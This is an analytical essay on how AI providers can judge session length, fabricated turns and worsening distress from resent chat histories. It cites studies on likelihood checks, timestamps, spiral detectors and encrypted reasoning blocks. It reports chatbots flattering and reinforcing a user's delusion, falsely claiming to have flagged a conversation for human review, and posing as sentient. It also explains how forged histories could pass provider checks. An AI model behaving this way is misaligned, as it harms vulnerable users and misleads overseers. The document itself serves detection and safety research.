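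Some evidence suggests a mechanism behind the better results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models compare what they had intended to say with the text that appears. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested this in Llama-3.1-70B by replacing its internal representation of the user's question with that of a different question. The change could make the model disown a reply it had written freely, or accept as its own a reply whose opening the researchers had supplied. A stateless model can make this comparison because the request still contains the original question. But if the client has changed the question, the model compares the reply with the wrong intention.

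### How a likelihood check works

A provider doesn't have to ask the model for its opinion. It can instead calculate how probable the claimed reply is under the model, using the token probabilities that the model produces as it reads. As *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) sets out, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For a reply of *T* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*ₜ with *t* = *T* at the end, that follows a context *c*:

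*p*(reply | *c*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *c*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(last token | *c*, all earlier tokens).

This number is tiny even for a genuine reply. If the model gave each of 150 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole reply would have a probability of about 3 in a quadrillion. The provider therefore uses the average surprise per token,

*S* = −(1/*T*) × log *p*(reply | *c*),

which is 0.22 in this example. (The unit is the nat, used with natural logarithms.) It then compares *S* with the usual range for replies that the model is known to have written. A much higher value suggests another author.

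Models process their own text differently from other text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, was three to four times lower on its own output than on other text. Five models from different companies each had their lowest entropy on their own replies, even when all five had answered the same prompts. But among models of about 70 billion parameters, the gap between their own replies and other models' was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token, and at 2 billion parameters it almost vanished. The models tested were also much less capable than the best current ones, so the size of the gap in current models is uncertain.

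### Why likelihood is weak evidence of authorship

Random sampling makes genuine replies vary. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. It picks the second token 10% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 25% of the time at a temperature of 2. An operator may have used a higher temperature for an earlier reply, and the history doesn't record that setting.

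The provider could detect a fabricated history much better if it knew the random seed, the starting number from which the software generates its random choices. *DiFR* (2025), which presents a way to check whether a service is running the model it promises, uses a known seed to make the expected output almost fully determined. Without the seed, a statistical check has to accept many different replies as valid. A client's transcript doesn't normally include the seed, so the provider would have to store or recover it.

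The model or the context may also have changed since the earlier reply. If the provider has updated the model, it needs to run the check on the old version. If the client has cut, edited or compacted the conversation, the reply may no longer follow the text that prompted it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that text written under a role persona was at first surprising to the same model in its default persona. An operator that changes a chatbot's character halfway through a conversation could therefore make genuine earlier replies look as if the model hadn't written them.

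The measurement is slightly noisy even when nothing has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that token probabilities often fluctuate between identical requests because other requests in the same batch and differences in hardware and software affect the calculation.

Averaging surprise over a whole reply can hide small edits. Suppose someone changes one word in a 150-token reply, and that token's surprise rises from 0.2 to 8 nats. If the other tokens stay about as likely, the average rises by only 0.05 nats, half the smallest gap between models in the 70-billion-parameter comparison. Yet the edit could change "you should not confront them" to "you should now confront them". The provider could look for single surprising tokens instead, but genuine replies contain those too, especially at high temperatures.

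A forger can also get past the likelihood check with a script that poses as a distressed person, sends messages to the model and saves its replies. Every assistant turn will pass because the model did write it. But a detector of worsening sessions depends mainly on the user's messages, and the check can't expose the script that wrote them. Their likelihood under the provider's model is very weak evidence of who wrote them, because the provider has no model of how this particular person writes.

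### Does fabrication matter for wellbeing?

Forged chat histories probably hide few real crises, so one could argue that a wellbeing detector can ignore forgery. Most distressed people use an app that doesn't let them write the assistant's replies, and it is hard to see what they would gain by pretending to have had a calmer conversation. No study cited here measures how often distressed people forge their histories.

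A detector that treats a fabricated history as real can raise false alarms. Suppose the operator of a counselling app wants the model to respond well to suicidal messages and includes a worked example in every request. A detector that reads the example as part of the conversation will find a suicidal user each time, even when the actual person is asking how to change their password. Borrowed test conversations and imported chats cause the same error, and fiction can too. Anthropic says the suicide and self-harm classifier in its own app also flags fictional scenarios about these subjects. The app responds by showing a banner with sources of support, so a mistake does little harm.

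False alarms can outnumber real cases even if seeded text is uncommon. In a hypothetical million conversations, 1,000 involve a person who is getting worse and 10,000 contain invented or borrowed distress. A detector that flags 80% of each group raises 800 alarms about people who need help and 8,000 about text that doesn't describe the current user. Only one alarm in eleven is about a person in trouble, before counting any other mistakes. The operator could tell the provider which turns are examples, but the provider would have to trust those labels.

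Filtering out suspicious text would create more errors. When Giovanny and colleagues compared defences against manipulated conversations, the classic pattern-based filters flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. A check against stored history caught all 126 alterations for each model, with no false alarms. The design nearly guarantees this result, since any change makes the history differ from the stored record. A detector with only the text has no such record.

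A provider that tries to discount fabricated distress may also discount real distress, because someone who pastes in old messages, switches apps or writes in an unusual style could look like a tester. When the only question is how to reply, mistaking a real person for a test is much more harmful than the reverse. Someone in danger may not get a helpline number, whereas treating a test as real just sends the number to a script.

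## Does a long history mean a long session?

A provider concerned about long sessions can be badly misled by counting the messages in each request, even if every turn is genuine. The length of a conversation can mean four different things, and a provider can determine only two of them from a request.

### Four meanings of length

The provider can count the tokens in a request and the user messages on the active path, but it can't tell how many messages the person actually sent or how many hours have passed.

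The table shows the four measures at the end of the five-hour session described earlier, in which the person reworded an old message and regenerated some replies.

| Measure | Last full request | The same request, cut to 19 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the request | 11,850 | 2,850 |
| User messages on the active path | 40 | 10 |
| User messages actually sent | 60 | 60 |
| Hours elapsed | 5 | 5 |

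Cutting the history reduces the first two figures by about three quarters and doesn't affect the other two. The measures can also diverge when the history is intact. For example, someone who sends one short line every ten minutes from midnight to six in the morning adds about 36 messages but very few tokens.

### What the message count can prove

Suppose that a client never adds user messages that the person didn't send in this conversation. Call the number of user messages in the request *V* (for visible) and the number that the person has sent *S*. Appending a message raises both by one. Regenerating a reply changes neither, and editing, branching, cutting and compacting can only make *V* fall behind. Therefore

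*V* ≤ *S*.

The visible count is a lower bound on the number of messages the person sent. In the example, the provider can conclude that the person sent at least 40 messages from the full request, and at least 10 from the shortened one. The real number is 60. The provider has to leave out any summaries or reminders that the operator's code added under the user role, or *V* will be too high.

The bound covers everything since the conversation began, which may span several sittings. Forty messages could come from one night or from forty evenings. A long history therefore makes a long session more likely but doesn't prove one. A short history doesn't rule out a long session, because every session starts with a short history, and the person may have opened a new chat after hours in another. If an app keeps only the last 10 user messages, the count stops rising at 10, and a rule that suggests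 a break after 50 messages will never take effect.

Some invented figures show how weak this evidence can be. Suppose 2% of requests come from people more than four hours into a session. Suppose also that 30% of those requests contain at least 40 user messages, compared with 3% of all other requests, mostly from threads that people have returned to over several days. A request with at least 40 user messages then has a 17% chance of coming from a long session. For a request with fewer messages, the chance falls only from 2% to about 1.5%.

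Imported or invented turns make even the lower bound wrong. If someone moves an old chat with 200 user messages into a new app and asks one question, *V* is 201, although they have sent only one message in this session. A developer who puts five sample questions before each real one causes the same error on a smaller scale. Since neither is being dishonest, a provider that trusts the client's good faith still has to know that the client added no turns, and it can't establish that from a single request.

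### Estimating time from the text

Estimating time from typing speed would give much less than the five hours. Suppose the person types 40 words a minute and a token is about three quarters of a word. A 150-token message then has about 112 words. The 40 user messages in the full request would take about 112 minutes to type, and the 10 that remain after shortening would take about 28. Even all 60 would take about 168 minutes, a little over half of the five hours.

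This estimate assumes that the person typed every word. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) explains why the number of input tokens doesn't show how long a person took to produce them. One user may type a few words slowly while thinking, and another may paste a long passage. At 40 words a minute, a 20,000-token report would take more than six hours to type but about a second to paste.

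Very long inputs are common enough to distort the averages. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations shared through public links. The user messages averaged 135 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,821, which suggests that a few were extremely long. Counted the same way, the average user message in WildChat has 1,993 tokens. At the rates above, a message that long would take 37 minutes to type.

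The model's writing time is much easier to estimate, because the provider knows how fast the model generates text. At 100 tokens a second, the 39 replies in the full request take just under a minute. If each reply also came with 300 tokens of reasoning, the total would be about three minutes. Writing time is a firm minimum for the session's length if the model did write the replies. But it is useless for measuring a session that lasted five hours, because the person spent nearly all of that time reading, thinking, typing or doing something else.

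Some of the conversations that Yan and colleagues collected have a timestamp on each turn, which shows how long each side took to reply. After the researchers removed the most extreme values, ChatGPT took 18.4 seconds on average to reply, and its users took 1,580 seconds (about 26 minutes) to send their next message. On Grok, xAI's chatbot, the averages were 24.6 and 931 seconds. Waiting for the user therefore made up 97% to 99% of an average exchange. People choose which chats to share, so the timing may differ in chats they keep private.

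These waits are hard to predict from the text. The correlation between the length of a reply and the time until the next user message was only 0.034 on ChatGPT and 0.021 on Grok, even though longer replies take longer to read. In a simple linear model, reply length would explain about 0.1% of the variation at most.

Multiplying the number of messages by a typical gap doesn't reliably show how long a session lasted either. *REALTALK* (2025) recorded ten pairs of people messaging each other, rather than a chatbot, over 16 to 21 days. The median gap before a response was 2.2 minutes, but the mean was 21 minutes because a few gaps were very long, up to 27.9 hours. For 40 messages, which have 39 gaps between them, the median gives a total of about an hour and a half and the mean gives nearly 14 hours.

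### Long histories that are not long sessions

A long document makes a chat's requests large from the start. If someone pastes the 20,000-token report and asks one question, that request is already larger than the last one in the five-hour session. Counting user messages instead of tokens avoids mistaking a long document for a long session.

Agents, models that work through a task by calling tools, can also fill a history with very little human input. In an experiment described in the blog post *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, Claude Opus 4.8 received a single prompt for each task, which was to recreate an existing program. Its runs lasted 85 minutes on average and almost three hours at most, and the person who wrote the prompt could have been away for nearly all of that time.

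Transcript length was a good guide to running time across the agent runs in the same project (a correlation of 0.91), because the model and its tools were doing all the work. In a chat, most of the time passes on the person's side, so the number of tokens is a poor guide to how long the session lasted.

Chats that people resume after hours or days are harder to recognise, because the person did write all the messages. The programmer Willison (2026) often leaves coding sessions for an hour, a day or longer before returning to them, and had 11 such sessions open when he described the habit. He estimated that he spent more time prompting in these "stale" sessions than in recently started ones. A detector that treated a long history as a long sitting would be wrong about much of his work.

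*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analysed ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 people and found that one history could contain several unrelated topics. The researchers split the longer histories wherever consecutive prompts had too few words in common. A per-request detector could do this too, since the method needs only the text. But the splits don't show when a session ended, because someone can return to the same topic a week later or change topics in one sitting.

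### What timestamps add and who vouches for them

Studies of pauses rely on recorded times. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) used logs with no conversation identifiers, so it first rebuilt 40,065 threads from other clues, then calculated each pause from the messages' logged times. A per-request detector has no such log, but an operator can write a timestamp into every message.

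In the five-hour example, timestamps would show the first message at 20:00 and the last shortly before 01:00. They would also distinguish this session from a thread that someone had visited on forty evenings. A long gap would appear between message 20 and the reworded message 21, although the detector couldn't tell whether the person had been resting or writing the 20 messages on the abandoned branch. After the history was shortened, the timestamps would cover only the last 10 user messages, so the operator would have to state the start time somewhere else, such as in the instructions.

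The operator vouches for all of these times. Its server may have recorded them, or its app may have copied them from a phone whose clock was wrong. The provider can compare the newest timestamp with the request's arrival time on its own clock, check that the times run forwards, and use the estimate of generation time to test whether each gap was long enough for the model to generate the reply.

Such checks can catch faulty software, but a careful forger would pass them. For an experiment in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote a program to generate realistic timestamps. It simulated how fast people read and type and how fast a model responds, with some random variation. They then made three versions of each conversation with identical words, changing only the timestamps to show a small, medium or large gap before the last message.

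Because the operator has to put the times in the message text, a person could type something that looks the same. A detector that reads times from the messages therefore needs a way to recognise the ones the operator's software wrote.

Timestamps and message counts are both assertions, but timestamps from a reliable operator are still much better evidence of a long session because they describe elapsed time.

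### Can a model tell how much time has passed?

Ordinary code can subtract one timestamp from another, but a model's own ability to track time matters when the provider relies on the model to detect a long session and, for example, suggest a break. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had been telling users to go to sleep and often got the time wrong. Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT's text model seemed to make up a duration when people asked it to track how long a conversation had lasted.

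Controlled tests have found similar errors, even when models estimate how long their own work took. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked models for an estimate right after they finished a task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and 30 seconds for agent runs that lasted ten minutes. GPT-5 was closer, estimating 32 seconds for tasks that took 19.

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* found that more recent coding agents were better at estimating elapsed time, but they relied on traces of time in their transcripts, such as file dates and the durations of software tests. With access to a clock, they almost always gave the right answer. Without one, they were off by only a few percentage points as long as they stayed in their original session. Their estimates became much worse when the researchers sent a reconstructed transcript through an API, and the error doubled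 when the researchers also removed every mention of time. An ordinary chat request is most like this last condition.

Models often seem to use the number of turns as a substitute for time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer before a deadline. When agents running a chat version of GPT-5.1 learned the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. Telling them the remaining time at every turn raised this to 32%. When the limit was a number of turns instead, they reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations.

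Keeping track of time was only part of the difficulty in these negotiations. A vague reminder to act urgently, without numbers, worked even better than the countdown. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever reached a deal under a time limit, with or without updates.

Cheng and colleagues found signs of the same substitution when they tested whether 18 models would look up information again after a pause. A stock price needs checking again after an hour, for example, but the radius of the Earth doesn't. Random choices would match human judgement 50% of the time. The best result was just over 55% without timestamps and no more than 65% with them. Models looked things up more often in longer conversations, whether or not they had timestamps. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces examined from six Qwen3 models contained a timestamp. If a model judges session length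 this way, its estimate is little more than a message count and has the same faults.

Other models do follow timestamps closely. Wang and colleagues asked six models which of two replies had taken longer to generate, and in one test gave the longer reply the shorter recorded time. The two models trained to reason at length followed the recorded times in at least 98% of cases, compared with 27% to 83% for the other four. This is right if the times are accurate, but it could lead a model to accept false ones.

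Models may also overlook timestamps that can't be right. In *TIME*, Das (2026) built a benchmark of 77 short dialogues, some of which contain impossible dates or times that run backwards. Qwen3-32B scored 32 out of 100 without reasoning and 37 with it. It was particularly weak at noticing long gaps and irregular time. Special training raised its score to 65.

A model can also have the current date and fail to use it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested chats in which a user returns after the date of an appointment, such as a medical check-up, and asks how to spend the evening. Even when the models had looked up the current date, 42 of 92 answers treated the appointment as still to come. Across several versions of the test, in 116 of 346 cases the model's reasoning noted that the date had passed but its answer ignored this. Results differed widely between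 models. After checking the date, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 20 of 24 answers, and the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21.

The mistake in the appointment test disappeared in every model when the researchers added a note that the date had passed. Cheng and colleagues had seen little improvement from giving models the exact length of a gap. One likely reason for the difference is that the note gave the models the conclusion, whereas a model told of a three-hour gap still has to decide whether it matters.

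An operator that wants a model to respond to long sessions would therefore do better to calculate the time in code and tell the model the result, for example that the person has been writing since 20:00 without a break of more than 15 minutes. Newer models may need less of this help, but they can only use times that someone has supplied.

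## Do signs of a worsening conversation survive in the history?

A trajectory signal, such as rising distress, should survive in a resent history better than the length of a session does, because it shows in what the person writes, while elapsed time reaches the provider only if someone records it. How well the signal survives depends on which messages the client sends and how many of them the detector reads.

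In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues explain why clinicians want signals that a conversation is getting worse. They argue that risk often builds up across a dialogue instead of arising at a single tipping point, but most safety tests score only one reply or a fixed handful of turns. Harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

### Last message, recent window or whole history

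A detector can read the last message, a recent window (such as the last five turns) or the whole history. This choice determines which conversations it can tell apart. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) grouped 810 simulated chats by how the chatbot's behaviour changed from turn to turn, and found four patterns: risk stayed low throughout, concerning behaviour built up gradually, it appeared soon after the first turn and stayed high, or it rose and then declined.

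A detector that sees only the last message can't tell a gradual rise in risk from an early one, because both end high, or a full recovery from a chat that was never risky. A window of recent messages shows whether risk is still rising, but once risk has levelled off, the gradual and early patterns look the same. A detector that sees the whole history can distinguish all four patterns if the client hasn't cut off the start.

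Grading each exchange on its own can still be the right choice. The judge in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) scores each exchange using a description of the scenario but not the earlier exchanges, because a model's earlier behaviour could bias the score for its latest reply. A detector built this way can still find a trend by comparing the scores.

### A "stateful" detector doesn't need stored state

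Engineers call a detector stateful if it carries something forward from one message to the next. Write *m*ₖ for message number *k* and *h*ₖ for the detector's running summary after reading it. The detector starts from a fixed *h*₀ and updates the summary with each message:

*h*ₖ = *f*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *m*ₖ).

A stateful detector doesn't require the provider to store *h* between requests. When a request arrives with messages *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, the detector can start again from *h*₀, apply *f* to each message in turn and arrive at the same *h*ₙ. It needs the messages in order, and a complete resent history supplies them.

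Storing the summary saves work. If the detector reads only the user's messages, the forty-message chat takes forty updates with a stored summary and 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 without one. A stored summary also still reflects an alarming message that the user later edits out of the history, while a recomputed one doesn't.

### DeepContext

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the security vendor Highflame that keeps a running summary of the conversation. A small language model turns each user message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, giving more weight to words that matter for known attacks. A recurrent network (the *f* in the formula) combines those numbers with its summary of the earlier messages. The network learns how much of the old summary to keep at each step. A final classifier reads the updated summary together with the latest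 message, so that an openly dangerous request stands out even after a long harmless conversation.

The test set had 800 harmless conversations and 210 multi-turn jailbreaks, in which someone tries to get past a model's safeguards over several messages. DeepContext scored an F1 of 0.84. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of attacks caught. Two well-known open guards, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian, each scored 0.67. Granite Guardian's precision was close to DeepContext's (83% against 86%), but it caught 57% of the attacks, compared with 83% for DeepContext.

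The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain comes from the recurrent design. Highflame trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, including other samples from some of the test collections, and the rival guards didn't have that training. The attacks were also longer than the harmless chats, with a median of seven turns against four, so length alone may have helped the detector tell them apart.

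DeepContext also looks for hostile users, not distressed ones. An attacker has a goal, and the attack succeeds at an identifiable point. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that psychological risk lacks this structure and may emerge gradually without anyone intending it. A similar network could learn to track distress, but it would need different training data, and the 0.84 doesn't predict how well it would do.

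### What spirals look like in real chat logs

In October 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published an analysis of a conversation in which ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had discovered a powerful new form of mathematics. The conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Adler applied open-source classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT. They flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*).

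A signal this frequent would survive even if most of the history were cut. If 85% of replies carry it, a request with only nine replies should still contain seven or eight flagged ones. But a share that high has little room to rise, so it can show that a conversation is in a bad state without showing whether it is getting worse. Adler's figures also come from one man's chats, with no ordinary conversations for comparison, so they don't show how often the classifiers would flag harmless ones.

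Even a detector that reads all the history it receives might not have seen this whole conversation. A million words is about 1.3 million tokens, more than the largest context window of current Claude models. ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" for human review, although it had no way to do so. A detector therefore can't trust such a statement in the history to show that anyone raised an alarm.

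*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. A language model labelled each message for 28 behaviours, using the three previous messages as context. Its labels matched the human raters' majority view 77.9% of the time. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. Suicidal thoughts appeared in only 69 messages, or about one in 5,700. Losing half the history would still leave many examples of the common behaviours, but it could remove every message that showed suicidal thoughts.

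Some of these behaviours were also followed by longer conversations. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued for more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who were already attached to the chatbot may have kept talking anyway. Still, a detector can read such a message in a short window and treat it as a warning that the chat may be long.

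### How much of a spiral fits in a short window?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long one delusional message influences later ones, using what appear to be largely the same chat logs. It gives this as a half-life, the number of turns after which half the influence is gone.

| Influence | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 |
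| User on their own later messages | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 |

The user's effect on the chatbot was strongest at first but faded fastest. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies was the largest influence.

With a half-life of 2.52 turns, only about 6% of a message's influence remains after ten turns. In this model, a ten-turn window contains nearly everything that helps predict whether the next message will be delusional. A spiral can last much longer than that because each new delusional message renews the influence. A short window may be enough to recognise a spiral, but it won't show how it developed.

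The chatbot's replies matter as much to this estimate as the user's messages. If an operator's software drops old replies to save space, or the client rewrites them, the detector loses the part of the record that influences the estimate most on average.

The half-lives show that some messages tend to follow others, which doesn't prove that the earlier ones caused the later ones. The labelling model was also given the three preceding messages when it labelled each message, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike than they should be.

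Dependence can be harder to find in a short window than delusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations with an automated, privacy-preserving tool. It describes people who repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a single conversation. Each of these messages looks like an ordinary request for help with writing. The sign of dependence is the repetition, and an API request cut to ten user messages can show at most ten instances of it.

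### Detectors for distressed users

Akpinar and her colleagues at Microsoft built a detector that reads only the chatbot's replies. It looks for eight behaviours, including claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human company and promising to agree whatever happens. A lightweight classifier screens each reply, and a language model then checks the suspicious ones. On replies labelled by a human annotator, the detector averaged a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.79.

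The detector flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies in chats from people who had been through spirals, compared with 1.5% of replies in a random sample of English WildChat chats. The flags also clustered: once a behaviour had appeared, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely to appear in the next reply as its overall rate would suggest, except for one behaviour that was too rare to measure. For the behaviours that could be measured, a run of flags therefore provides information that a single flag doesn't.

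This detector scores each reply separately, so a provider can run it on every reply in a resent history. At the rates above, the 39 replies in the forty-message chat would produce about six flags in a spiral and fewer than one in an ordinary chat. If the app had cut the history to nine replies, a spiral would produce one or two flags. The share of flagged replies would stay about the same, but the provider would have much less evidence of a real pattern. Akpinar and colleagues warn that a single flag is not evidence of harm. The real gap in flag rates between the two kinds of chat may also be smaller, because the spiral data came from a collection built around harmful exchanges.

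Role play causes errors that a longer history doesn't necessarily fix. When a language model judged replies from the companion app Replika without the first classifier, it flagged 26.7% for claiming a physical body. About three quarters of those replies contained actions between asterisks, the usual way to narrate a scene in role play.

In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) instead built a detector that reads each user message along with all the previous turns to identify risk of self-harm or violence. They work for or collaborate with Sword Health, a company that sells digital health care. They tested the detector on synthetic conversations that psychologists had labelled, and it recognised 92% of the risky conversations but only 57% of the risky turns.

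The difference is partly due to timing. The detector's first alarm came at the same turn as the psychologists' in 55% of the risky conversations and at least two turns later in 21%. When more than one psychologist found a conversation risky, they chose the same starting turn only 61% of the time. A signal that depends on the exact turn when a conversation became risky is therefore unreliable even with a complete history. A delayed detector can also miss the risk, because the person may edit out the alarming message before the detector reacts to it.

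False alarms are also a problem at the scale of a public chatbot. The Sword Health detector wrongly flagged 15% of the safe conversations. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The two studies looked for different things, but a detector with Sword Health's error rates would raise more than 160 false alarms for each correct one if it searched for a problem that affects one conversation in 1,000.

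### Why reading more can mean noticing less

The whole history contains the most information, but safety classifiers often perform badly on long inputs. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 classifiers, counting strict and loose settings separately, on short passages hidden in harmless Wikipedia text, with total lengths from about 250 to 32,000 words. The average share of harmful passages caught fell by about 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. WildGuard dropped from 86% to almost zero, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard dropped only from 84% to 69%. Longer inputs mainly caused the classifiers to miss harm, since their average accuracy on harmless passages hardly changed.

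Most of the decline came from dilution. Average detection fell from 76% to 25% when the researchers filled the extra space with harmless Wikipedia text, but only from 85% to 68% when they filled it with copies of the harmful passage. In the last request of the forty-message chat, a single message makes up about 1.3% of the conversation, so one disclosure among everyday talk could be diluted. A chat in which most replies reinforce a delusion is closer to the test with repeated copies, and a classifier should miss it less often.

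Albrethsen and colleagues saw a similar effect with jailbreaks. Three of the four language models they compared had a lower F1 when given the whole conversation than when given only the last five turns, and the fourth had the same F1 both ways. Llama Guard 4's F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.42. The Sword Health detector showed no decline with length, but only 47 of its 400 test conversations had 19 or more turns.

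Chen and colleagues split long inputs into chunks, which raised the average performance of six classifiers by 22%. The settings depended on the input's length and on whether it was a prompt or a reply. For a chat, a provider could score each message together with the few before it, then use ordinary code to look for a trend in the scores. The classifier needs those earlier messages because a question like "how long would it take?" means nothing without them.

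The early history also affects the model's reply. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave current models real histories from people who had been through delusional spirals and scored what the models said next. Adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation to the start of a history raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. So a provider that wants to predict a bad reply has reason to consider the early messages, even if its classifier handles them poorly.

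Shortening a history may make the next reply safer, but it also removes the record of how the conversation developed. Adler recommends gently nudging users to end long sessions and start new chats. That may help someone leave a spiral, but if it doesn't, the detector has only one message to analyze when the new chat begins.

### Eight risk scores

Suppose a classifier gives a person's eight messages these risk scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

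0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7.

A straight line fitted to all eight scores rises by about 0.09 per message, and one fitted to the last three rises by 0.10. The recent window thus gives nearly the right slope, and the last message alone shows the current level. But the window starts at 0.5, so it leaves out the chat's start at 0.1 and shows a rise of 0.2 instead of the full 0.6. Someone who had been at 0.5 for a week before getting worse would produce the same three scores.

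Suppose the person goes back and rewords the sixth message more calmly, so that it scores 0.2. The next request has six user messages and no longer includes the three highest-scoring ones. Suppose instead that the app compacts the conversation after the eighth message. The summary smooths out the differences and scores 0.36, the average of the eight, and the person's ninth message scores 0.4.

| What the detector reads | Scores | First | Highest | Slope |
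|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Last three messages | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Last message | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | None |
| History after the edit | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Summary and ninth message | 0.36, 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

After the edit, the highest visible score is 0.4, and the slope over the last three messages is −0.05, which suggests an improvement. After compaction, the chat looks mild and almost steady, although the person's score was 0.7 one message ago.

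A summary can also exaggerate a trend. If it replaces only the first five messages and its score equals their average, 0.22, the detector reads 0.22, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The slope is then 0.15 per item, because five messages now count as one step.

With the same scores, storing a running summary makes little difference when the history is cut, but more when it is edited. The summary here starts at zero and, after each message, becomes the average of its old value and the new score. After all eight messages it is 0.60, and recomputed from the last three alone it is 0.56. After the edit, a summary recomputed from the request is 0.25. If the provider had stored the summary after the eighth message and then added the reworded message's score, it would be 0.40, because the three deleted messages would still count.

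### Which signals last?

Cutting the history removes the starting level, the total rise and the time the rise began, but leaves the current level and recent direction. An edit leaves the starting level but may remove the highest score and the recent rise. Compaction by the client can damage both ends of the trajectory.

Signals that recur throughout the conversation degrade most slowly. If most of the chatbot's replies flatter the user or endorse a delusion, almost any surviving stretch will show it. As the history shrinks, the count of such replies falls, but their share of the messages changes much less. A disclosure that the person makes only once, such as not having slept for two days, is lost when its message is removed, unless a summary preserves it.

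A calm history is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one. Alarming messages may have been edited or cut, and even a complete, calm transcript doesn't prove the person is well. Morrin and colleagues note that two people can write similar things in very different mental states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say the least.

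## What do signed reasoning blocks prove about earlier turns?

A client can write or change almost anything in a chat history, but it can't forge a valid reasoning block. Many models reason before they answer, and the provider returns this hidden reasoning in encrypted form so that the client can send it back on later turns. Since September 2026, Anthropic has used these blocks to check whether anything before them has changed. This prefix check gives the provider some evidence about the transcript that doesn't depend on trusting the client. But Anthropic designed it to stop others from copying Claude's reasoning, and a safety detector can use it to answer only a few of the questions that matter for a long or worsening session.

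### How a provider recognises its own reasoning

Authenticated encryption uses a secret key to scramble the text so that nobody without the key can read it, and to add a tag, a short code calculated from the scrambled text and the key. When a block comes back, the provider calculates the tag again. If even one character has changed, the tags don't match and the provider can reject the block. Nobody without the key can calculate the right tag for an altered or invented block.

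Green (2026), a cryptographer, examined reasoning blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic for the blog post *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*. Their size varied with the amount of reasoning, and altering any part that looked encrypted produced an error. Anthropic calls its encrypted field a "signature", but Green found no sign of a digital signature in the usual sense, which anyone could check with a public key. Only the provider can check an encrypted block, so an operator or researcher with a saved transcript would have to ask the provider whether its blocks are genuine.

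Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the encrypted field contains Claude's full reasoning, while the readable text beside it is only a summary by another model. On many recent models the readable text is empty by default, and the API ignores anything a client writes there. A detector that runs on the raw request should also ignore the readable text, because Claude never reads it.

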